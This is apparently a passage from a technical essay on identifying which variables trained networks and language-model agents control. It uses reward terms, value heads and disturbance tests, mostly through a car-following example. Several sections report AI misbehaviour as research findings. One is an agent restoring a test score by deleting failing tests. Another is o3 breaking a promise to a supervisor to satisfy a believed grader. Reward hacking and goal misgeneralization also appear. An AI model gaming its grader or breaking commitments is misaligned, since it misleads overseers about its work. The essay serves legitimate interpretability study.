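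*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Semarx Research, gives a recent example of how to push a network mid-run. The researchers froze networks trained to make a simulated two-legged body run, let each run settle, then introduced one of eight changes, such as an outside force, different gravity or noise in the readings, for a total of 168 trials. They wanted to detect faults rather than find controlled variables. Their own measure, computed from observations and actions, detected 89% of the changes, while monitoring the reward detected 44%. This is another reason to log more than the reward, though an undisturbed reward may also mean that the network compensated. The investigator also needs the settled stretch before the push as a baseline. At this stage her pushes only have to make things move, at a size and speed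 the network can handle. Choosing disturbances that separate particular rival candidates can wait until she has a list.

She needs a few more distinct settled conditions than the most flexible formula has adjustable numbers, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can usually fit any two settled conditions. Suppose she records lead-car speeds of 10 and 20 m/s and finds settled gaps of 20 and 40 m. A headway of 2 seconds fits, but so does a fixed buffer plus a braking distance that grows with the square of the speed, $13.3 + v^2/15$. At 30 m/s the two candidates predict gaps of 60 m and 73 m, so a third speed distinguishes them. Five lead-car speeds, three starting gaps and four kinds of push (including no push) make 60 conditions. With five repeats, each with different sensor noise, that is 300 runs, or five hours of simulated driving at a minute each.

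### Quantities that are steady because nothing moves them

Control makes a quantity steady, but a quantity can also be steady because nothing disturbs it, so the steadiest quantities are not necessarily good candidates. For example, if a network sets only a car's acceleration on a straight road, the steadiest quantity is the car's sideways position, which nothing ever moves.

Kennaway distinguishes control from steadiness of this sort by requiring that a control system draw on a source of energy to hold its variable in place. A nail keeps a plank still, and a ball in a bowl rolls back after a push, but neither is controlling anything. The ball is easier to mistake for a control system because it returns. A car with a fixed throttle behaves like the ball, since air drag grows with speed and so, after a brief push, the car's speed drifts back without any help from the network. A variable may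 also be steady because something other than the network controls it. If the simulator holds the lead car at 10 m/s, that speed will be very steady in the log even though the network plays no part in controlling it.

The remedy is to compare each quantity's variance with the variance it ought to have had. Powers computes this expected variance by adding the contributions of the actions and the disturbances as if they were unrelated, and then takes

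$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{expected}}}{V_{\text{observed}}}}$$

An uncontrolled cursor gave $S$ values between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. A controlled cursor gave values of −4 to −9, meaning its spread was between a fifth and a tenth of what was expected. For the sideways position, $S$ is undefined because both variances are zero, so the investigator should push the car sideways or drop the candidate. Powers's calculation needs only the logs and knowledge of how actions and disturbances affect the quantity. In a simulator, she can also rerun each push with the actions frozen. This reveals the effects of drag and of the lead car's steady speed, which remain when the network does nothing.

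### Runs to keep back

The investigator should set aside some runs for the final test before she looks at any of this. At the 1% pass rate assumed earlier, about 950 useless formulas would pass her search by chance. If passing by chance on the runs she searched doesn't make a formula more likely to pass on fresh ones, only about 10 of the 950 will pass the final test.

Machine learning researchers routinely hold back data for this reason. She should hold back whole runs, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, and include conditions that appear nowhere else. From the 300 runs, she might hold back all 60 at one lead-car speed, plus one repeat of each of the remaining 48 conditions. That leaves 192 runs for drawing up candidates, fitting their reference values, and training any probe or sparse autoencoder. If she revises the list after seeing the results on the 108 held-back runs,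 she needs new ones, which are easy to generate in a simulator. Holding runs back protects only against chance matches. It won't separate the two candidates in the invented network, because "gap minus twice the speed" is zero whenever the headway is 2 seconds, so they will pass or fail together on the fresh runs too.

### Language-model agents

The same reasoning applies to the coding agent, though the items in its log take different forms. A language model reads text and writes more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the program around it runs some of that text as commands. The observations are all the text the model received at each step, including its instructions and the output of earlier commands. The actions are the text it wrote and the commands it issued. The state consists of the machine's files, test results and free disk space.

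The investigator should measure the state herself after every step, because the transcript shows only the parts of the state that the agent checked. A script can run the tests after each edit and save the number that fail where the agent can't see it. She can record activations only if she has the model's weights. Because every token has its own set of activations, she will probably save them only at a few fixed places, such as the end of each command's output. If she can reach the model only through a company's interface, she has no activations, value output or reward components, and must draw her candidates from the text and the state.

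Changing the machine between two steps, for example by breaking a function or filling the disk, makes a clean disturbance. A new instruction such as "keep 5 GB free" does not, because it may change the reference value without disturbing the variable. A variable can also stay steady without the agent controlling it. If a clean-up program deletes temporary files every hour, free disk space will stay level even if the agent ignores it.

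Repeats need the most care. The model gives each possible next token a probability and the program draws one at random, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge at the first token. A repeat is a run from the same saved point, with the same transcript and an identical copy of the machine, but new random draws. The experimenter needs one set of repeats with the disturbance and another without it, because the agent may break or fix tests even without the disturbance.

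Suppose the number of failing tests ends at 0 in 20 undisturbed runs. In 20 more runs she breaks a function, which should raise the count to 3, and the agent repairs it in 16 of them and leaves it broken in 4. These runs end with an average of 0.6 failing tests, so the remaining effect is 0.2 of the expected 3. An agent that always repaired most of the damage could produce the same average, so she should also keep the result of each run. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, since 16 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true repair rate from about 56% to 94%. She could remove the randomness by making the program always take the most probable token, but then her 20 repeats would be nearly identical, and people who use the agent with random draws may never see a run like them.

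## Candidates from the training reward

The reward formula is the one thing the engineers wrote down about what they wanted from the driving network. It is short, and although it doesn't list what the network controls, the investigator can use it to generate candidates before running any experiments. She can do this in three steps, which borrow from research on rewards. Nobody seems to have combined these steps with the test for the controlled variable.

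1. Write the reward as a weighted sum of components, including any caps, floors and penalties that the training program applies.
2. Turn each component into a candidate by giving it a formula, a reference value or range, a time scale and a disturbance.
3. List the quantities that went along with reward in the situations the network met during training, and add them.

### From reward terms to candidates

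Suppose the driving network earned this reward for each second of driving:

$$R = 0.05\,v + B - 0.1\,a^2 - 0.00125\,v^2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $a$ its acceleration. $B$ is 1 while the gap is between 10 and 40 m, and 0 otherwise. The formula rewards speed and a reasonable gap, and penalizes jerky driving and energy use, which in this simple version grows with the square of the speed.

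The gap term gives a reference range of 10 to 40 m, and the smoothness penalty is lowest at an acceleration of 0. The speed term gives no reference, because "as fast as possible" isn't a value that a control loop can compare the speed with, so there is no error to reduce. The energy term doesn't give a useful reference either, because its penalty is lowest when the car is parked.

Together, though, the speed and energy terms on an empty road, $0.05v - 0.00125v^2$, peak at 20 m/s, where they are worth 0.5 per second. A car $d$ m/s from the peak loses $0.00125d^2$, so speeds from 18 to 22 m/s lose at most 1% of the peak. The investigator can write down "own speed, 18 to 22 m/s on an empty road". She chooses the 1% tolerance, and 4% would double the width of the range. When the terms are too complicated to maximize algebraically, she could take the range in which the quantity stayed late in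 training, although that shows only where it was, not whether the network acted to keep it there.

A push can show whether the network has a set point. If the simulator raises the car's speed to 25 m/s on an empty road, a network that controls speed at 20 m/s will brake, while one that drives as fast as the engine allows will keep the throttle open and let air drag slow the car.

The four reward terms give three candidates. Energy here depends on speed alone, so the energy and speed terms give the same candidate. None of the three fits the invented network.

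| Candidate | Reference | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 18–22 m/s | Settles at 10 m/s behind a lead car doing 10 m/s |
| Gap | 10–40 m | Closes a 25 m gap to 20 m, though both are in range |
| Acceleration | 0 | Accelerates when the lead car jumps forward, though it could have held its speed |

### Quantities that went along with reward

The reward has no term for time headway, but it favours time headway when combined with the training situations. Suppose the lead cars in training drove at between 5 and 20 m/s. The gap term rewards gaps of 10 to 40 m, which correspond to headways of 2 to 8 seconds at 5 m/s and 0.5 to 2 seconds at 20 m/s. The only constant headway that earns this reward at both speeds is 2 seconds.

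A constant gap of 25 m would also earn the gap term, but with a larger smoothness penalty, because the car would have to copy every change in the lead car's speed $u$. A car that keeps a 2-second headway accelerates at $(u - v)/2$, so it responds more gently. If the lead car's speed rises and falls once every 10 seconds, the smoothness penalty at a 2-second headway is about 39% of the penalty at a constant gap.

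This shows that the reward favours headway over a constant gap, but training may not have found the better rule, and some rule with no simple name might earn more than either. The result also depends on the lead cars' speeds. If they had driven only between 10 and 20 m/s, any headway from 1 to 2 seconds would have earned the gap term throughout, and the formula would not have favoured 2 seconds. So the investigator should ask the engineers for the training situations as well as the code.

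The general principle comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). If a network gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as for reaching the goal. Game-playing networks have learned such substitutes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a network that ran to the right through its level instead of collecting the coin. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examines a maze network that headed for the top-right corner even when the maze had no goal.

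When there are too many quantities to reason about one by one, the investigator can compare each formula on her long list with the reward across training runs. She should include runs from early in training, because nearly all late runs earn a high reward and so differ little. A plain correlation can miss a quantity whose best value is in the middle of its range. For example, if a headway of 2 seconds earns more than 1 second or 4 seconds, the correlation between headway and reward may be near zero. For such quantities, she should correlate the reward with the distance from the best value instead.

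### Shaping terms

Engineers often add reward only to speed up learning, a practice called shaping. If the driving network starts each run 100 m behind the lead car, it earns nothing from the gap term until it happens to come within 40 m, so the engineers might also reward it for getting closer. An investigator who reads the code could mistake this extra reward for part of the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The engineers choose a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every situation a number. For a step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, they add

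$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 by which training multiplies reward for each step of delay. Over a long run the additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

as long as the potential can't grow without limit. Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The starting situation $s_0$ doesn't depend on anything the network does, so every policy receives the same extra total and their ranking stays as it was. (If runs end, the engineers have to set the potential at the end to zero.)

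Suppose the potential is minus the distance of the gap from 25 m, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A car that moves from 25 m to 20 m in one step immediately loses 4.95 in reward. It then gains 0.05 on every later step that it stays there, and the discounted sum of those gains is 4.95. The potential therefore gives the car no net incentive to keep a 25 m gap, even though "gap, with a reference of 25 m" looks like an obvious candidate in the code.

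The investigator should still keep the candidate, but near the bottom of the list. The theorem is about the best policy, and training usually stops short of that. When several policies earn nearly the same reward, the shaping term may influence which one training reaches.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward can change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the reward. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such additions. In one from the 1990s, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in a loop and collected its shaping reward again and again. A difference of potentials can't produce this, because (ignoring the discount) it adds up to zero around any loop. The investigator can therefore check a term she doesn't recognise by seeing whether it adds up to zero over a stretch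 of driving that ends in the situation where it began. If the engineers give 1 point per metre of approach and deduct nothing for falling back, a car that drops back 5 m and closes up again earns 5 points every time.

These riskier terms seem to be the usual kind. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, notes that most successes in robot learning used direct shaping without the guarantee. A shaping term in real code therefore deserves a proper candidate unless it passes the loop check.

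### Splitting a language model's reward

Some rewards for language models are already divided into parts. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) describes a weighted sum of terms for correctness, length and formatting. The length term peaks at a target length, falls beyond it, and is zero for answers more than twice the target length. Unlike the speed term, the length term has a set point, but the target depends on the stage of training, so the list of candidates should include earlier targets as well as the last one.

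*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a reward against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that drops to zero for any answer under 60 words. Without this floor, the model had learned to give very short answers, which all earned the same low reward and so left no reward differences to train on. The floor gives a one-sided candidate, an answer length of at least 60 words.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader scores separately, so each criterion can become a candidate. Automatic graders, such as the tests that check a coding agent's work, require closer attention to the exact scoring formula. If the score is the share of tests that pass, an agent can restore a full score by deleting the failing tests, so the list of candidates needs to include "share of tests passing" as well as the numbers of failing and passing tests.

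The hardest reward to split comes from a preference model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It produces one score, and the investigator has to infer the parts. She can start with measurable features of the answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people gave an answer one standard deviation longer than average 5.56 more rating points, after allowing for the prompt, the model that wrote it and its position. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Length had the strongest association, though the survey of what people value in an answer hadn't asked about it. The model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variance within conversations, and adding all the features raised this only to 25.6%, so a list made only from features that are easy to count would miss most of what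 affects people's ratings.

A correlation computed across all prompts can also hide a component of the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method for removing length bias from preference models. Across all prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But length still affected the scores of answers to the same prompt. After the correction, the four strongest preference models scored longer answers lower on a set of general instructions and higher on maths problems. An investigator who looked only at the overall correlation would have dropped length as a candidate.

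The investigator can avoid this by editing answers and checking whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to propose reasons why a preference model favours one answer, each limited to a single behaviour that a small edit could add or remove. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares scores for rewrites with the same content and different lengths. Such edits show what the preference model responds to, but she still has to find out which of those features the trained language model learned.

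### Which proxies survive training

A proxy is something that raises the reward but only tends to accompany what the engineers want, such as length in place of thoroughness. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a preference model and subtracted a penalty for length. They ran training four times at each of three penalty sizes, including zero. The heaviest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and cut its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 0.56 to 0.41, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. They attribute this to the length penalty discouraging hedging and to preference models tending to reward confident answers.

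With no penalty, expressed confidence stayed at its pre-training level. So a proxy in the reward can have no effect on the trained model until the engineers change another term. The investigator should split the reward used at the end of training into its components, and also list whatever correlates with any feature the engineers penalised. The experiment used one small model and one preference model, so the shift from length to confidence may not occur elsewhere.

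A proxy can also spread beyond the situations in which it earned reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward component for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the component tended to score answers to the same problem higher if they mentioned one of the creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But as mentions of the creatures increased during training with the personality on, they increased by nearly the same proportion with it off. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the personality, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI found many examples that mentioned them in GPT-5.5's training data.

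This habit is a good reason to list "creature words per thousand words" as a candidate, but it doesn't show that the model controls that rate. If somebody deleted the creature words from its earlier answers in a conversation, a model that controlled the rate would use more of them afterward to compensate, while a model that had only become more likely to write "goblin" would continue at its usual rate.

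Other tendencies may not come from the reward. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind. They did this across eight training runs that combined two starting models, two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, but the starting model and the data used to train it seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. An investigator should therefore run the same measurements on the model from before reward training. If it already held a candidate steady, the reward is probably not the explanation.

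### Reward itself, its causes, or neither

A network might instead control the reward and treat everything that leads to it as a means. This is easy to rule out for the driving network, because that network has no reading of the reward. The investigator can still compute $R$ from the logs and list it as a candidate. Moving the lead car from 20 m to 25 m ahead leaves $R$ unchanged, because both gaps earn the gap term, but the network still moves closer to the lead car.

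Turner argues that networks in general won't mainly pursue reward. In the kind of training he discusses, reward only makes rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The computations active when the button is pressed concern trash, so training strengthens those. Training could strengthen thoughts about the button only if the robot already had them. Turner calls a network a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

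An obvious objection is that training selects networks for high reward. Turner replies with the red-object point, that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. His reply counters the claim that reward must become the goal, but doesn't show that it can't, and he allows that networks may acquire weaker, secondary goals related to reward. He limits the argument to training without an explicit model of the environment, and says he hadn't analysed networks that start out as language models.

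Critics dispute how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in the same online community, reports that the writer gwern considers reward to be the target of a broad range of learning algorithms. Reward is most clearly the target in systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. A simpler training method might also produce a network that learns to plan this way on its own, and the training method would then be a poor guide to what the network does.

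Language models are a harder case for Turner because they have read about rewards and graders before reward training begins. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether such models act on what they believe a grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader favoured a behaviour and the company's leadership opposed it; in the other, these preferences were reversed. The difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. The design resembles Runkel's variation in which the Experimenter slides the paper and the knot follows the mark.

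The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its work only by breaking the promise. Late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly favored the grader's supposed preferences over anyone else's during training, while the balance between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. The increase was smaller and less certain in two of the four main evaluations.

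The researchers tested the method on three models they had built to please a known party (the grader, users or leadership), and it identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model built to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

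These results are strong evidence that reward training can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks a grader wants, at least on coding tasks. They don't quite meet Turner's criterion, because no model had to choose between a reward signal and a finished task. They also don't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

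For the coding agent, the list needs to include "the grader's approval, as the agent understands it". The investigator could measure this by listing the criteria the agent believes the grader applies and counting how many its work meets, with all of them as the reference. The investigator would then disturb this variable by changing the agent's belief about one criterion, without changing the machine or the instructions. If the new criterion concerns, say, the style of quotation marks, "number of failing tests" predicts no change in behaviour, so this disturbance can distinguish the two candidates. Højmark and colleagues caution that the answer may vary with the setting, since the same model could attend to graders in coding tasks and to the user's satisfaction in ordinary chat. The investigator would therefore have to run the comparison separately in each setting.

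## Candidates from the value head

The reward formula contains only what the engineers decided to score. The value head learns from experience which situations lead to reward, so its predictions can depend on quantities that are not in the formula, such as the driving network's headway. Researchers have examined value heads to find out what networks have learned, but apparently not to generate candidates for the test.

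### What the value head predicts

The value of a situation is the total reward that the network can expect from then on if it keeps acting as it does, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, the $R$s are the rewards at the steps that follow while the policy chooses the actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that could follow. Suppose the driving network follows a car at a steady 10 m/s with a 2-second headway, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per second. Under the reward from the previous section, it earns 1.375 per second, so the value of its situation is 1.375 / (1 − 0.99), or 137.5.

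The value function is this exact average, and the value head only estimates it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the critic usually learns from its own successive predictions. In the simplest version, the training program computes an error after every step:

$$\delta = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is positive when a step turns out better than the value head predicted. The program adjusts the value head to shrink the error, and adjusts the policy to make actions with positive errors more likely.

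The value depends on the policy as well as the reward. The driving network assigns a lower value to a headway of 4 seconds than to one of 2 seconds partly because it will accelerate to get back to 2, and acceleration reduces the reward. A network with a different policy would have a different value function under the same reward.

### Ridges in a map of the value

The investigator can choose two quantities, feed the value head a grid of artificial situations in which only those quantities vary, and plot its predictions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one tool for this, PolicyExplainer, which displays the value function over states but requires state features that people can understand.

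A plot of the value head's output against two quantities may contain ridges, lines along which the value is higher than on either side. If a ridge is diagonal, neither quantity alone determines where the value is highest, and the equation of the line suggests a formula that combines them.

In the driving example, suppose the network takes a second or so to correct a headway error, instead of correcting it instantly. To be exact, let it follow the cruise-control formula given earlier, with a reference headway of 2 seconds and both correction strengths at 0.5. If the lead car drives at the same speed as the network's car at every point on the map, the smoothness penalty for correcting an error adds up to

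$$\int_0^\infty 0.1\,a^2\,dt = \frac{(g - 2v)^2}{120}$$

(This ignores the discount over the few seconds that the correction takes.) At 10 m/s, the value is therefore 3.3 lower at a gap of 40 m than at 20 m, while at 20 m/s it is 3.3 higher. The value is highest along $g = 2v$, or $g/v = 2$. No reward component contains this ratio, but the investigator can read it off the map.

The ridge would be easy to miss. A penalty of 3.3 is only 2.4% of the value at 10 m/s, while going from 10 to 20 m/s along the ridge adds 12.5. The map would mostly show a slope towards higher speeds and steep drops where the gap leaves the 10 to 40 m range, both of which follow directly from the reward formula. She can make the ridge visible by subtracting from each value the best value found at that speed.

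The ridge also gives a slightly wrong reference value. A car with a longer gap can use up the extra metres by driving faster than the lead car for a while, which earns a little more from the speed term. This moves the top of the ridge from 20 to 21.5 m at 10 m/s and from 10 to 12.2 m at 5 m/s, but leaves it at 40 m at 20 m/s. A line fitted to the ridge is about 2.9 m plus 1.85 seconds times the speed, although the network holds a gap of exactly 2 seconds. The ridge shows where the expected reward is highest, so the investigator should take the reference value from the settled runs instead.

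How she sets the remaining readings also matters. If she kept the lead car at 10 m/s over the whole map, she would find a single peak near a gap of 20 m and a speed of 10 m/s. That would suggest "gap, 20 m", the same wrong candidate she drew from watching one run.

The investigator learns less from a ridge when the engineers have written the ratio into the reward. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) specifies a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) gives the full efficiency reward at a gap that grows with the car's speed. The reward formula would already have supplied the candidate, but she could use the network to check whether her mapping method finds the expected ridge.

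For quantities that change in steps, a researcher can edit one thing at a time. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using a network trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health. They predicted which edited situations should have the higher value and counted how often the value head's outputs matched. One prediction was that the value should be higher when the player has both a diamond in view and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it than when it has only one or neither, and this held in 95.61% of cases.

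In 82.25% of cases, adding water to the surroundings raised the value, and the rise was larger for a player with low health and no water left than for players with full health, full water or both. The corresponding figure for food was 83.24%. The reward depends on changes in health, not on the player's water level, so this result suggests "own water level" as a candidate. But the method only tests orderings that a researcher has thought of, while a map can show a ridge that nobody predicted.

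### Gradients

With more than two or three readings, a map becomes impractical. The investigator can instead compute the gradient of the predicted value with respect to each reading, which measures how much the prediction would change if that reading changed slightly. The investigator then combines the readings with large gradients into candidates.

Computing the value gradient only on settled runs can make a controlled variable look unimportant, because control keeps the network near the top of a ridge, where the value is nearly flat. In the driving example at 10 m/s, the gradient is about +0.025 per metre at a gap of 20 m and −0.23 per metre at 35 m, so the gap looks about a tenth as important in the situation the network maintains. Runs that start at the wrong headway solve this problem. The gap at which the gradient changes sign at each speed then traces the ridge.

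In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues applied a related method to a network that plays the video game CoinRun. The player runs through a randomly generated level, dodging enemies and buzzsaws, to collect a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the value head estimates the probability of finishing, discounted for time. They divided each prediction among the features in a middle layer of the network and found that the value head responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies. To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the weights to remove it. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed. The original network lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so it must also have detected buzzsaws in some other way.

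Some features had the wrong sign, such as a buzzsaw that appeared to raise the value. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happens when features occur together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If reaching the end should add 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. A gradient can't show which feature the network would follow if the two no longer appeared together.

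### Sudden drops

The investigator can also find the moments when the value falls sharply and look at what changed just before. She would check which formulas on her long list had left their usual range before most of the drops but seldom at other times.

A fall in the value does not always mean that something has gone wrong. In the Crafter experiments, the value started high and sank towards zero as the player used up the available achievements. The network has no memory, but its readings include the player's inventory. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late situations, the late inventory lowered the value in both situations for 89.1% of the pairs. The temporal-difference error mostly removes this effect, because if the player collects a reward of 1 and the value falls by 1, the error is about zero. So the investigator should look for large negative errors rather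 than falls in the value.

A drop can also come from a mistake in the value head. Searching for unusually large errors in the CoinRun network, Hilton and colleagues found a single step at which the value fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. At another step, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the player's behaviour. Checking the simulator's log would reveal both errors, since nothing relevant had changed in the game.

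### What happened when researchers moved the coin

CoinRun also provides the best evidence on how far to trust a value head. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The policy and the value head were separate outputs on top of shared layers. In training, the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the player still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

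In goal misgeneralization, a network keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. This differs from a loss of ability, in which the player gets stuck or dies.

Langosco and colleagues trained further networks with the coin placed randomly in some levels, to see how much variety would prevent the failure. Randomizing 2% of levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, made the player far more likely to go for the coin, and randomizing more levels helped further. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the project by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), read their chart as a threefold drop in the failure. A player can also hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a player that ignored the coin would miss it. Even the network trained with no random coins missed less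 often than that, so the coin may have had some influence.

Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). After training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, their player went for coins anywhere.

The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues suggest further kinds of candidate. A network trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the network still relied on location until the region was quite large. Another network learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials). A third earned reward for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests,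 it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. One candidate for this third network is therefore "keys not yet collected, with a reference of 0".

The researchers also proposed a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from lost ability. It compares how likely a path is if the player is heading for some goal square with how likely it is if the player follows a fixed rule for reacting to the cell in front of it. On paths they constructed in a 20 by 20 grid, the test assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed to a path to the old goal location, and 0.067 to a path in which the player had lost its ability. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

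### The value head and the policy disagreed

Langosco and colleagues averaged the value head's predictions in the CoinRun network over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though the researchers warn that the coin might still matter somewhat. From the value head alone, an investigator would propose "distance to the end wall, with a reference of 0" as the controlled variable.

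The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the policy was also aiming for the wall. The value peaked when the player was just left of the wall. If the policy were keeping the player at the wall, the player should have stayed there or come back after passing through. Instead, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to move right and the value head had learned to predict reward near the wall, though the engineers had rewarded neither moving right nor being near the wall.

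The wall candidate therefore failed something close to the test for the controlled variable, because the distance to the wall grew and the player did nothing to reduce it. "Moving right" isn't a complete candidate either. Like the speed term in the driving reward, it has no reference value.

The experiment is less clear about what goal, if any, the value head represented. In training, a player next to the end wall was always about to collect the coin, so a high value there was a correct prediction. The region beyond the wall never occurred in training, so predictions for it are guesses. The disagreement is solid evidence that a value head can point to the wrong candidate, but it can be explained without two competing goals.

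The result also depended on the choice of levels. jbkjr and Langosco ran the published CoinRun network from Hilton and colleagues on levels with moved coins. Coins had seemed to raise the value on ordinary levels, but on the changed levels they generally no longer did, and the player ignored them. An investigator who worked only from ordinary levels would have proposed the coin, which the policy didn't follow. Hilton replied in the comments that jbkjr and Langosco had used the changed levels both to pick out the important features and to measure their effect, so they might have overlooked a coin feature that still had a weak effect.

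### Why the value head can mislead

The value head has no part in choosing actions, so the policy doesn't need its output. Engineers can train the two as separate networks. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the critic then affects the policy only through the estimates of how well each action turned out. The separate policy network still carried 37% more information about the value than a policy that shared its layers with the critic, but this doesn't mean that the policy acts on that information.

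A value head can also average over situations that it can't distinguish. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) describes a network that learned to balance a pole under two strengths of gravity, with the same readings in both. Separate value outputs for the two conditions learned different values for the starting position, but a single shared output learned a value between them. If the driving network had trained on wet and dry roads without a reading for wetness, the ridges for the two conditions could blur into one that fits neither.

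Often there is no value head. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that PPO, a common training method, needs a critic as large as the language model, which roughly doubles the resources required for training. GRPO and its variants, now among the most widely used methods for training language models to reason, don't use a critic. They have the model answer each question several times and compare each answer's reward with the group's average.

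An investigator with a simulator and the reward formula can estimate the value function without the value head, by running the network many times from a given situation and averaging the discounted reward. A map with 30 gaps and 30 speeds, with 20 runs of 20 seconds at each point, takes 100 hours of simulated driving. Differences between gaps at the same speed appear within those 20 seconds, because the network has corrected its headway by then. These estimates remain valid in situations that training rarely visited, where the value head is least reliable.

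### Value signals inside language models

A language model's activations can contain a prediction of its own success even without a value head. Choi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the average reward of a model's answers to a question. The probe's inputs were activations from the end of the question and the end of the reasoning, and measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. The researchers excluded the answer that supplied these inputs from the average, so the probe couldn't simply learn to grade it. They compared the probe with a full-size critic on four models of up to 120 billion parameters, across mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. The probe was competitive with the critic and often more accurate, although the probe had access to more information.

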